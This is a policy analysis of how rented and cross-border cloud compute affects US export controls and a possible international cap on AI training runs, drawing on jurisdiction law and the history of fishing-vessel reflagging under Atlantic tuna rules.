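Renting increases China's access to advanced AI compute in 2026 by at least 60 per cent, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The figure comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), which calculates a lower and an upper bound.

For the lower bound, King added up the rentals that journalists had reported and got about 670,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost the same as Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

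King calculated the upper bound from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves 16 million. American frontier developers use about 5 million of those, and examining the smaller buyers more closely reduces the remainder to about 9 million. This is everything on the rental market, so Chinese companies could rent that much only by outbidding every other customer. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, if the reports are accurate.

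The increase could be smaller than 60 per cent. Some of the reported deals may be for capacity that is not yet running, and the percentage assumes that China already has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates imply a stock of around 2 million once smuggled chips are included, in which case an extra 670,000 would add about a third. Unreported deals would raise the figure, and King cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that put rentals at about a million H100-equivalents, an increase of at least 80 per cent. Cloud companies could work out the total from their own records, but as far as King knows they do not share such figures with the American government.

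These figures measure a response to export controls. They show that a large developer can do much of its work on foreign chips. They do not show how many developers would go abroad to escape a cap on training at home, since their own government could punish them for it.

### What American law allowed before November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The main concern then was ordinary business computing. The opinion became much more important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China.

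Since November 2023, BIS has required exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself operates. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied. Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell advanced Nvidia chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian firm.

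Some licences dealt with renting indirectly. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed certain chip sales to China, provided that buyers check their own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Such a condition applies only to buyers who need that licence.

Congress has tried to give BIS clear authority over rentals. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and at the end of July the new one was still waiting for a Senate vote. Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. The act would let BIS write rules on remote access and choose which chips, customers and countries they cover, but it would not itself forbid any rental.

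The House and Senate texts differ on which services BIS could regulate. The Senate text covers only infrastructure services, in which the customer rents machines and installs its own software. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, where the provider also supplies the training software, because a customer could train the same model on them. The House text appears to go further and include finished software, which could give BIS power over foreigners' use of American AI models as well as American chips.

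The Cloud Security Act, a separate proposal from June 2026, would let cloud providers in the United States voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such reports might expose a careless customer, but providers have little reason to report customers they profit from.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, before the Senate acted. An interim final rule applies immediately, while the public comments on it. Three months earlier, Stanciuc had reported that the Commerce Department had shelved its own drafts, including one on sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to a BIS press release (2026).

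BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer chips when the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the licence is required for moving the chips or changing their use. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, that change also needs a licence. Officials decide on applications case by case.

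The test applies to the company, wherever its engineers work, so a Chinese developer gains nothing by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Moving its headquarters and ownership out of China might help.

A volume of computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s. At that rate, the threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of the newer B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are about fifty times the threshold.

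At a third of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take about six and a half weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for an agreement, and more than twelve years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold is therefore about right for enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ operations, but far lower than necessary for a cap of 10²⁶.

A developer would not get around the rule by renting small clusters at many sites and using them together. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources and work over a network as a single whole. Running finished models is easier to divide among sites, because each site can answer users' questions independently.

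**The 90-day period.** Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so, or face future export restrictions. Running at a third of their rated speed, Tencent's rented chips could perform nearly 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A similar grace period in an agreement might let a developer finish a training run that the agreement was meant to stop.

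Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if their chip suppliers meet reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. The exemption covers only the country licences, so an American cloud company in Johor is still subject to the restrictions on Chinese customers.

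The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media or products in online shops. The exemption may matter a lot to ByteDance, whose main business depends on these systems. But the same chips can train a language model, so anyone relying on the exemption has to know how the customer uses the chips.

The rule still seems not to cover the rental of chips located in the United States, because those chips are neither exported nor transferred abroad. The rule may face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and Stanciuc had noted in August that BIS's power over cloud deals was unclear. The Remote Access Security Act would give that power a firmer legal basis.

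### How quickly the market reacted

Buyers and sellers had begun to adjust before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia had imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners abroad. Black-market prices for racks of its B300 chips had meanwhile risen to $2.8 million. Some companies that have trouble renting will apparently pay more for smuggled hardware.

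By 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, sellers had reportedly put thousands of Nvidia B300 chips on the market. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, cites GPU Mart, a firm that attributed the surge to the rule. One vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Restricting rentals may therefore lead to chips being resold to buyers the United States would object to even more, unless it controls resale at the same time.

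The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled by early December. That is a large reaction in just over two weeks, though delayed contracts may go ahead once the provider has a licence. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train their models at home and run them abroad, reversing their earlier practice. Running models abroad could stay under the rule's threshold because developers could spread the work over many unconnected sites.

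Rental demand can shift between countries within weeks, much faster than anyone can build a data centre. Long reservations slow this shift, because a developer that needs tens of thousands of connected chips must find an operator that has not already promised them to someone else.

### What the same tools could do for an agreement

Members of an AI agreement could require both chip sellers and data centre operators to check their customers. A seller knows its first buyer and can refuse to deliver, while an operator knows who is using the chips now and can cut them off during a training run. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects both to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The operator's check matters more for training, because tenants change long after the chips are sold. It is also easier to corrupt, because the operator loses rent by refusing a customer.

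How much an operator can see depends on the service. An operator that rents out bare machines knows who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips the customer has, and how much power they draw. It may be unable to see the code or data, particularly if the customer encrypts them. On a managed platform, the operator's own software runs the training job, so the operator can see much more. The Senate's narrow text would therefore leave out managed platforms, which are easier to supervise.

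An operator that rents out bare machines can still calculate the largest training run a customer could have done. An H100 running at a third of its rated speed takes about 840,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, so under a cap of that size, 840,000 chip-hours is a natural threshold for questioning a customer. Many harmless customers would exceed it, for instance by running a popular chatbot on 760 chips for seven weeks. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 84 million chip-hours, and operators would have far fewer customers to question.

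A developer could stay below either trigger by changing providers. It could train for two weeks in one country, copy the weights to another and continue there. The sites would not need a fast connection between them, and each operator would see only a moderate rental. Members could detect this only if operators reported large rentals to a common register that identified the real owner behind each customer. Without a register, members would have to rely on press reports, as King had to.

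Members' options narrow as more of the arrangement lies outside the agreement:

| Location of chips | Operator | Customer | What members could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member state | Any | Any | Inspect the site and stop the run |
| Non-member state | Company from a member | Any | Order the company to check and refuse customers |
| Non-member state | Company from a non-member | Developer from a member | Punish the developer at home |
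| Non-member state | Company from a non-member | Developer from a non-member | Withhold future chips or penalise the host state |

The American rule attempts what the last row describes. A Malaysian operator, its Chinese customer and the chips are all outside the United States, but the operator has to apply for an American licence because it wants to keep buying American technology. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. If an agreement included the main chip suppliers, its members could make the same threats against a haven.

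Those threats would do little against an operator that already has enough chips for a covered run, because it could finish the run and sell the model. They would also do little about smuggled chips, or about Huawei chips if China stays outside the agreement. Members would therefore do better to set conditions before delivery, for example by allowing large sales only to operators that accept inspections and report their customers.

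## Where a cross-border training run legally takes place

A training run on rented servers can be connected to half a dozen states, and an agreement covers the run only if it treats one of those connections as decisive. Suppose a company has its headquarters and engineers in state A, but employs the engineers through a subsidiary registered in B. They train a model on rented servers in C and D, store the weights in E, and sell access to the model in A. A cloud company from A runs the site in C, and a local firm runs the one in D. Of the five states, only A has joined an agreement that caps training.

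No AI agreement exists under which a court could have ruled on such a case, but the general law of jurisdiction already determines which states could make rules for this run and which could enforce them.

### Four grounds for regulating

A state may regulate an activity if it has a recognised connection to it, such as the activity taking place on its territory or having effects there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies these grounds to data centres, drawing on an American reference work, the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*. It treats effects as part of territory, but the two grounds lead to different results for a cross-border training run.

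| Ground | Connection it requires | States with a claim in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Part of the activity happens there | A (engineers), C and D (computation), E (storage) |
| Nationality | A person or company involved is a national | A (parent and cloud company), B (subsidiary), the engineers' home states |
| Effects | Conduct abroad has substantial effects there | A (sales), any state the model seriously harms |
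| Protection of vital interests | Conduct abroad threatens the state's security or basic functions | Possibly any state the model endangers |

Governments most often base jurisdiction on territory. An article on the OECD's website, *The geography of AI compute*, lists the power to enforce standards as one reason to want data centres at home.

B has a solid claim, even though it has only a company registration. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, which concerned the right to bring a claim on a company's behalf, the International Court of Justice treated a company as a national of the state where it was incorporated. The subsidiary is therefore B's national, even if it has no staff there. A can still order the parent company to control its subsidiary, although foreign governments have often objected to such orders.

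The effects ground comes largely from competition law, where governments have prosecuted foreign cartels for raising domestic prices. It fits the sale of access in A well but the training less well, because members would be capping training to prevent harm that has not yet happened. A state with no other connection to the run would have to argue that the risk of harm is itself a substantial effect.

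States have traditionally used the protective ground against a short list of acts, such as counterfeiting their currency or spying on them. A government that considers frontier training a threat to national security could try to add it to the list. Other states would probably resist, since the same reasoning would let any government regulate large training runs anywhere in the world.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

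A state has much broader power to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer when the steamer reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice found that Turkey had broken no rule by applying its law to the collision. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

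In the example, A can forbid the run, arrest the engineers, fine the parent and block the sales, because all of these are within its borders. It cannot send inspectors into the data centres in C and D or seize the weights in E unless those states consent. If the engineers, the parent and the customers were in B instead, A could still pass a law against the run, but could enforce it against almost nobody except the cloud company in C.

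A government can get round part of this limit by ordering companies to hand over data they store abroad. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not reach them. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data in their control wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues note that China also compels its companies to hand over data held abroad. Without entering E, A could likewise order the parent to produce a copy of the weights. But this would not delete the original or let A stop a computation in E.

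### Who operates the data centres

The cloud company in C gives A a jurisdictional hook, a connection that supports a legal claim over something otherwise outside a government's authority. Richardson and colleagues estimated how common such hooks are. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool the same question about data centre projects in each of 193 countries, and searched by other means when it gave no clear answer. They checked every entry by hand. Their sample contained 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so they used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

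| Operator | Projects | Investment | Investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The foreign-operated share is about 49 per cent of investment and 36 per cent of projects, excluding Chinese companies' data centres in China. The study's figure for investment is higher, at about 53 per cent, because it includes those data centres even though they are not foreign-operated.

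Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity American law reaches. They took 54 per cent to be in the United States and assumed that American companies operate 48 per cent of the rest, which gives a total of 76 per cent. Using the 56 per cent figure for AI projects instead gives 80 per cent. The newer estimate of where AI chips are gives about 82 per cent, if 72 per cent are in the United States and American companies operate 56 per cent of the 18 per cent outside both the United States and China.

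These figures are rough. The true American share could be higher than 48 per cent, since American companies account for three quarters of the investment whose operator is known, or lower, since Chinese projects are under-reported. Data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction boom. The study found large investments in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so even an agreement between the United States and China would lack this basis for jurisdiction there.

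On this basis, A could order its cloud company to enforce the cap on customers in C, but C could order the same company to keep the servers running. Richardson and colleagues stress that such a claim gives a government control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates and any agreements with the host country allow it. They expect that the United States will have to negotiate such claims with host countries. A local firm runs the site in D, so A has no operator there to give orders to.

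Host governments know that foreign laws can apply to data centres on their territory, and some want to prevent this. Canada has long warned that data in the cloud may fall under foreign law wherever the servers are, according to *Sovereign 2.0* (2026). The same paper describes France's SecNumCloud label, which certifies cloud services partly on their protection from other countries' extraterritorial laws. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* reports that the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to keep non-EU providers from running sensitive workloads. Such measures protect hosts from foreign interference, but they would also remove one way for an agreement's members to apply their laws to data centres outside it.

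### Three layers of control

The operator is one of three points at which a foreign state can influence a data centre. *人工智能计算主权*, a Chinese posting of Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's paper on compute sovereignty, distinguishes between the country where the computing power is located, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and the nationality of the company that supplies the chips. In the example, the site in C counts as C's by location and A's by ownership. If the chips are Nvidia's, it counts as American by chip supplier.

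Few countries control even two of these layers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a study of nine large cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe. The study found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips, spread across 33 countries. Nine of those countries had only chips suited to running finished models. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own providers, though the count leaves out smaller local firms.

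Chips are the most concentrated layer. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed processors in every AI project that disclosed its chips. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects it tracks, and that the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April 2026. Operators from member states may therefore become less common abroad while the chips remain American. Members could still withhold new chips, but they would have fewer ways to stop a run in progress.

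### How existing laws choose a location

Whether the EU's AI Act applies mostly doesn't depend on where training happens. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is in the EU. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the output is used in the EU. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, left both rules in place.

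If A were an EU country, the subsidiary in B would fall under the EU AI Act when it first sold access to its model in A. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that online access, downloads and cloud services all count as placing a model on the market. The subsidiary would have to appoint a representative in the EU, document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, it would normally also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

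Some of these duties begin before any sale. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that trained a model in C and D and used it only for research outside the EU would probably have no duties to the Commission. This is a serious gap for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous models from existing.

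According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), California's SB 53 regulates developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, requires them to report safety incidents, and sets penalties of up to $1 million. It defines a frontier developer by the amount of computing power used and doesn't mention where the chips are. Some duties arise on deployment, when the developer must publish a report about the new model. The law would suit the example well if A were California, since the people who run the training are there. However, it requires transparency and does not cap training.

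None of these compute thresholds would impose a duty on E merely for hosting the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) observes that such thresholds apply to training, not to running the finished model.

### What training abroad did to a British copyright claim

Copyright law depends on where an act takes place. British copyright, for example, applies only to acts in the United Kingdom. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion, claiming among other things that Stability had copied its photographs during training. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Stability replied that it had trained the model entirely in two American data centres run by Amazon.

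Getty Images accepted by trial that it had no evidence that Stability AI's training took place in the UK, and it abandoned its training claims, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The court therefore never decided whether training on copyrighted photographs without a licence is lawful. In a later ruling on the form of the order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge had the order state that Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Even so, the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) draws the practical lesson that companies can train abroad without British copyright law applying to that training.

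Getty also argued that the downloadable model was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids importing. If this claim had succeeded, it would have kept the model out of the UK even if all the training had happened elsewhere (DLA Piper, 2025). The judge accepted that an article can be intangible but dismissed the claim because the weights had never contained copies of the photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). She gave Getty permission to appeal on what she called a novel and important point, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

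The second claim is the more useful guide for an AI agreement. It failed because of the definition of a copy, which would not matter under a law against importing or selling any model trained above the cap, wherever the training took place. Such a law would still face Getty's problem of proof, because usually only the developer knows where its chips were and how long they ran. Members could put the burden of proof on the seller by admitting only models with verified training records.

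### One run on several sites

The servers in C and D may work on the same model at the same time. Earlier research that Rahman cites found it technically feasible to join 23 large data centres, drawing 10 gigawatts in all, with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. A developer might split training this way simply because no single site can get enough electricity.

A training run split between states can exceed a compute cap even if the share in each state stays below it. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations, and the sites in C and D each perform 6×10²³. The model takes 1.2×10²⁴ operations to train, but if each state counts only the work on its own soil, neither has a covered run. An agreement would need to count the whole run, much as the American remote-access rule adds together linked data centres.

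Rahman's May 2026 paper concludes that developers could use distributed training to evade existing and proposed limits on compute, and that regulators cannot assume frontier-scale training needs one large, detectable cluster. The paper relies on a simulation that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so it is stronger evidence that the weakness exists than of how well such a run would work in practice. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, and adding chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

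If Rahman is right, rules based on people and companies become more valuable as rules based on buildings become less reliable. Somebody has to plan a run, pay for it and collect the weights, however many sites it uses. In the example, those people are in A, where they can also report the run.

### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Moving a data centre outside every state's territory does not by itself remove it from state jurisdiction. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state has sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. From 12 to 200 nautical miles, it has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and over installations built for economic purposes. A barge of servers moored in that zone might count as an installation or as a ship, and the classification could change which state has jurisdiction. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of the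 state where it is registered, and its owner can often choose that state.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state of registry also keeps jurisdiction and control over a satellite in orbit, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Satellite owners have less choice of registry than shipowners, because only a launching state may register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A state outside the agreement could still qualify by procuring a launch from someone else.

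If the company moved its servers from C to a ship registered in a sixth state, that state would take C's place, and A's claims over the engineers and the parent would stay the same. Running a data centre at sea is also difficult in practice, because it needs a great deal of power and a fast data link, which it would most easily get from the shore. Orbital computing began on a tiny scale in November 2025, when the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100. Members with rockets could refuse to launch a larger system, but their inspectors could not visit one already in orbit.

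### Which connection an agreement should use

An agreement could apply its limits according to where the chips are, where the run is controlled from, or where the ultimate parent company has its seat, or it could apply them if any of these places is in a member state. The table shows the result of each rule when A is the only member.

| Deciding connection | Does the cap cover the example? | What it misses |
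|---|---|---|
| Site of the chips | No | Members' developers who train in non-member states |
| Control of the run | Yes | Teams abroad, including those that rent members' chips |
| Seat of the ultimate parent | Yes | Companies based abroad, including those that use members' chips or engineers |
| Any of these | Yes | Runs with chips, control and parent all outside |

The site is the easiest connection to verify, because a data centre is large and the host state can inspect it. The site is also the easiest connection for a developer to change, as the Chinese companies that rent chips in Southeast Asia have shown.

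A test based on control would place a training run where the people who do the work are, but control needs a careful definition. It could mean the power to start, stop or change the run, together with possession of the weights. Even then, a company could divide that power among offices in several countries, or have engineers in one country prepare everything and a colleague in another give the final command. An agreement could address the second case by covering anyone who knowingly takes a substantial part in a run.

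A company's ultimate parent is usually public knowledge, and the American remote-access rule already uses it. A test based on the ultimate parent would attribute the run to the parent of the subsidiary in B, without anyone having to establish who gave which order. But a joint venture between companies from several states may have no single parent, and a company may be able to move its seat without moving its staff.

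Applying the cap when any one connection exists would leave the smallest gap, but it would also create overlapping claims. If C joined as well, both A and C could act against the run, and they might give the operator conflicting orders. To reduce this problem, the agreement could give the host state the first duty to act, since it can enter the building, and require the others to step in if it fails. Some duplicated work seems acceptable when a single run could defeat the cap.

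A ban on selling models trained above the cap would add another connection, the market where the model is sold. It would make a run abroad less profitable, but would not deter a government or company that wanted the model for its own use. None of these rules would apply if a company from D trained a model on chips in D and used it only there.

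## Fishing fleets and ships that change flag to avoid rules

A ship flies the flag of the state where it is registered, and on the high seas normally only that state has jurisdiction over it, including the right to stop or inspect it. An owner who dislikes one state's rules can therefore register the ship in another. *Flags for sale* (Petrossian, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice to the sixteenth century, when British vessels used Spanish flags to get round restrictions on trade with the West Indies.

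A ship flies a flag of convenience when its owner registers it in a state with which the owner has little connection, often for laxer rules. Many of these flags come from open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. Treaties that limit catches on the high seas are a close parallel to an AI agreement, because some states are not members and fishing vessels have a long record of moving between member and non-member states.

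### How a new flag frees a vessel from a quota

States manage high-seas fish through regional fisheries bodies. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), for example, limits the catch of several species, and its members must keep their vessels within the limits. These limits do not bind non-members, because a treaty binds only the states that have accepted it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to cooperate in conserving high-seas fish, but leaves unclear whether they must join a fisheries body or accept its limits.

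Suppose a member has a quota of 2,000 tonnes of tuna and gives 200 to a longliner, a vessel that sets long lines of baited hooks. The owner wants to catch more, so he sets up a company abroad, perhaps with no staff, and sells the vessel to it. He still controls the vessel and collects the profits. The company then applies to an open registry in a non-member state. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, found in a study from about 2002 that registration could take less than a day if the papers were in order. The crew paints a new name and home port on the hull and returns to the same fishing ground.

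The vessel can now catch 400 tonnes without exceeding any quota that applies to it. The member keeps the vessel's former quota of 200 tonnes and can give it to another vessel, so all 400 tonnes come on top of the agreed total.

Some registries do not ask for proof that the previous flag state has deleted a vessel from its register, so a vessel can be on two registers at once. Belize told the FAO that owners were moving to other registries without getting this proof, which let them avoid its penalties. Penalties could also be trivial. In 1993, Panama fined 11 vessels about 2,000 Canadian dollars after the north-west Atlantic fisheries body supplied evidence against them, though it eventually withdrew their registration.

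### Which flags owners choose

*Tracking elusive and shifting identities of the global fishing fleet* (Park, Van Osdel and colleagues, 2023) combined a decade of satellite positions with identity records for about 35,000 vessels. It found that potentially unauthorised or internationally unregulated vessels did about 17 per cent of high-seas fishing. It also found that 116 states were involved in reflagging and that 20 of them accounted for about 80 per cent of cases, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Research Helps Unmask Shifting Vessel Identities in the Global Fishing Fleet*.

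Most reflagging took place in a handful of ports, and a vessel could change flag without visiting either its old or its new flag country. Las Palmas in the Canary Islands and Busan in South Korea were among the busiest ports for reflagging, according to a news release on the study *Tracking the elusive and shifting identities of the global fishing fleet*. Fleets with a lot of reflagging were more than five times as likely to consist of foreign-owned vessels.

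The 17 per cent is not a leakage rate. It is based on public records, so some of these vessels may have had unpublished permits. Others might have fished in the same places even if there had been no agreement. Owners also have legitimate reasons to change flag, such as a genuine sale.

Petrossian and colleagues tested 38 possible reasons for choosing a flag, from taxes to the treaties a country had ratified. They measured a flag's popularity by its share of all foreign-owned fishing vessels. Eight factors were statistically significant in the 2013 data and ten in the 2018 data. Some of these results are probably due to chance, because the significance level was 10 per cent, at which about four of 38 irrelevant factors would pass.

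Four results were strong in both years. Countries with popular flags had worse port inspection records, received more European Union warnings about illegal fishing, had more fishing agreements with foreign countries, and belonged to more regional fisheries bodies. Whether a country had ratified the main fisheries treaties made no significant difference.

A shipowner may prefer a member state that supervises its vessels poorly, because it can offer both weak enforcement and legal access to fishing grounds, which a non-member often cannot. If membership in an AI agreement made it easier to buy chips, the most attractive place for a developer might likewise be a member that rarely inspects its data centres.

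The study also shows that a country can lose its foreign-owned fishing fleet within a few years. In March 2014, the EU banned imports of fish caught by Cambodian vessels. Cambodia had 61 foreign-owned fishing vessels in 2013 and none in 2018. The number in Honduras fell from 178 to 6, perhaps because its government wanted to avoid a similar ban.

Some of this business probably went elsewhere. The 12 flags that were most popular in 2013 lost 279 foreign-owned vessels over the five years, while all other flags together gained 132, or 47 per cent as many. These totals are only a rough guide to displacement because they do not track individual vessels. Owners may have scrapped some of the lost vessels or sold them to local companies.

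### The Atlantic tuna bans

ICCAT's members could not arrest a Honduran vessel on the high seas, but they could refuse to buy its fish. *Estimation of Unreported Catches by ICCAT* (Restrepo, 2004) reports that 50 to 60 per cent of the Atlantic bluefin catch enters international trade, and that most of that goes to Japan, an ICCAT member. In 1992 ICCAT decided that imported frozen bluefin must have papers stating the vessel's flag and where the fish was caught. It extended the rule to fresh bluefin a year later. Members could then compare what a country's vessels had sold with what the country had reported.

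At its 1996 meeting, ICCAT told members to ban bluefin imports from Belize, Honduras and Panama. The bans on Belize and Honduras began in August 1997, while Panama had until January 1998 to show that it had brought its vessels under control. The United States imported no bluefin from any of the three, but it joined the ban to close a potential alternative market for vessels shut out of Japan, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species Fisheries; Import Restrictions* (1997).

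By October 2000, Honduras had responded by cancelling the registration of 228 of its 269 international fishing vessels and suspending the other 41, according to the FAO. It also closed its registry to such vessels while it worked to comply with ICCAT's rules. Belize, which had one of the world's ten largest fishing registries, removed 668 ships in 2001 as part of an effort to repair its reputation.

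The United States ended its ban on Panama in 2000. ICCAT decided to lift the bans on Honduras in 2002 and on Belize in 2003. By then, ICCAT had also acted against other flag states. The table combines the dates of American bans from the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Final Environmental Assessment, Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis, and Regulatory Impact Review* (2004) with the membership list in ICCAT's *Report for biennial period, 2024-25* (2025).

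| Flag state | Imports banned by the United States | ICCAT member at the end of 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Belize | Bluefin 1997, swordfish 2000, bigeye 2002 | Yes |
| Honduras | Bluefin 1997, swordfish 2000 | Yes |
| Panama | Bluefin 1998 | Yes |
| Equatorial Guinea | Bluefin 2000, bigeye 2002 | Yes |
| Cambodia | Bigeye 2002 | No |
| St Vincent and the Grenadines | Bigeye 2002 | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | Bluefin, bigeye and swordfish 2004 | Yes |
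| Bolivia | Bigeye 2004 | No |
| Georgia | Bigeye 2004 | No |

The list grew partly because owners reflagged their vessels, and ICCAT recognised that many had done so to avoid its rules. Bolivia, which has no coast, had become a flag state for ocean-going tuna vessels. The US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, NOAA (2003), reports that when ICCAT lifted the ban on Belize, it also warned Costa Rica, Cuba and Togo, which had recently become involved in the fishery.

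ICCAT therefore began to act against vessels as well as flags. It listed the vessels longer than 24 metres that had permission to fish, and members agreed to refuse tuna from any large vessel not on the list. A second list named vessels that ICCAT presumed had fished illegally. The first list was the more important change. Owners had been able to evade a ban on one country by moving to a flag that ICCAT had not yet noticed, but now they also needed the new flag's government to get the vessel onto the list.

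A procedure that ICCAT adopted in 2006 makes trade bans a last resort. Each year ICCAT identifies states that have failed to control their vessels, explains its reasons and gives them a chance to respond. It may then drop the matter, keep the state under review or recommend a ban. It should normally cut a member's quota before considering a ban on that member's fish. ICCAT reviews every ban annually and can quickly restore a lifted ban if the state again fails to control its vessels.

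Treating members and outsiders alike also lowers the legal risk, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict discrimination between trading partners. *Catching On?* (Lack 2007) notes that nobody had yet tested such bans in a WTO dispute. The body that manages southern bluefin tuna had considered bans on four countries but did not impose them, partly because of doubts about WTO rules.

### Whether the unreported catch fell or moved

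The best catch data are for bigeye tuna. Restrepo estimated that unreported catches were 5 to 10 per cent of the Atlantic total in the early 1990s, rose to more than 20 per cent in the late 1990s and fell to around 5 per cent by 2004. An ICCAT stock assessment (2005) put the peak at 25,000 tonnes in 1998. Lack cites an estimate of 7,580 tonnes for 2002, about 70 per cent below the peak.

The timing of the decline in unreported catch fits the bans reasonably well. The first bans covered only bluefin, so a vessel from Belize could still sell bigeye to members. ICCAT recommended bans on bigeye in 2000, but the unreported catch had begun to fall before members put those bans into effect, and Restrepo credits the decline to several measures, including the vessel lists.

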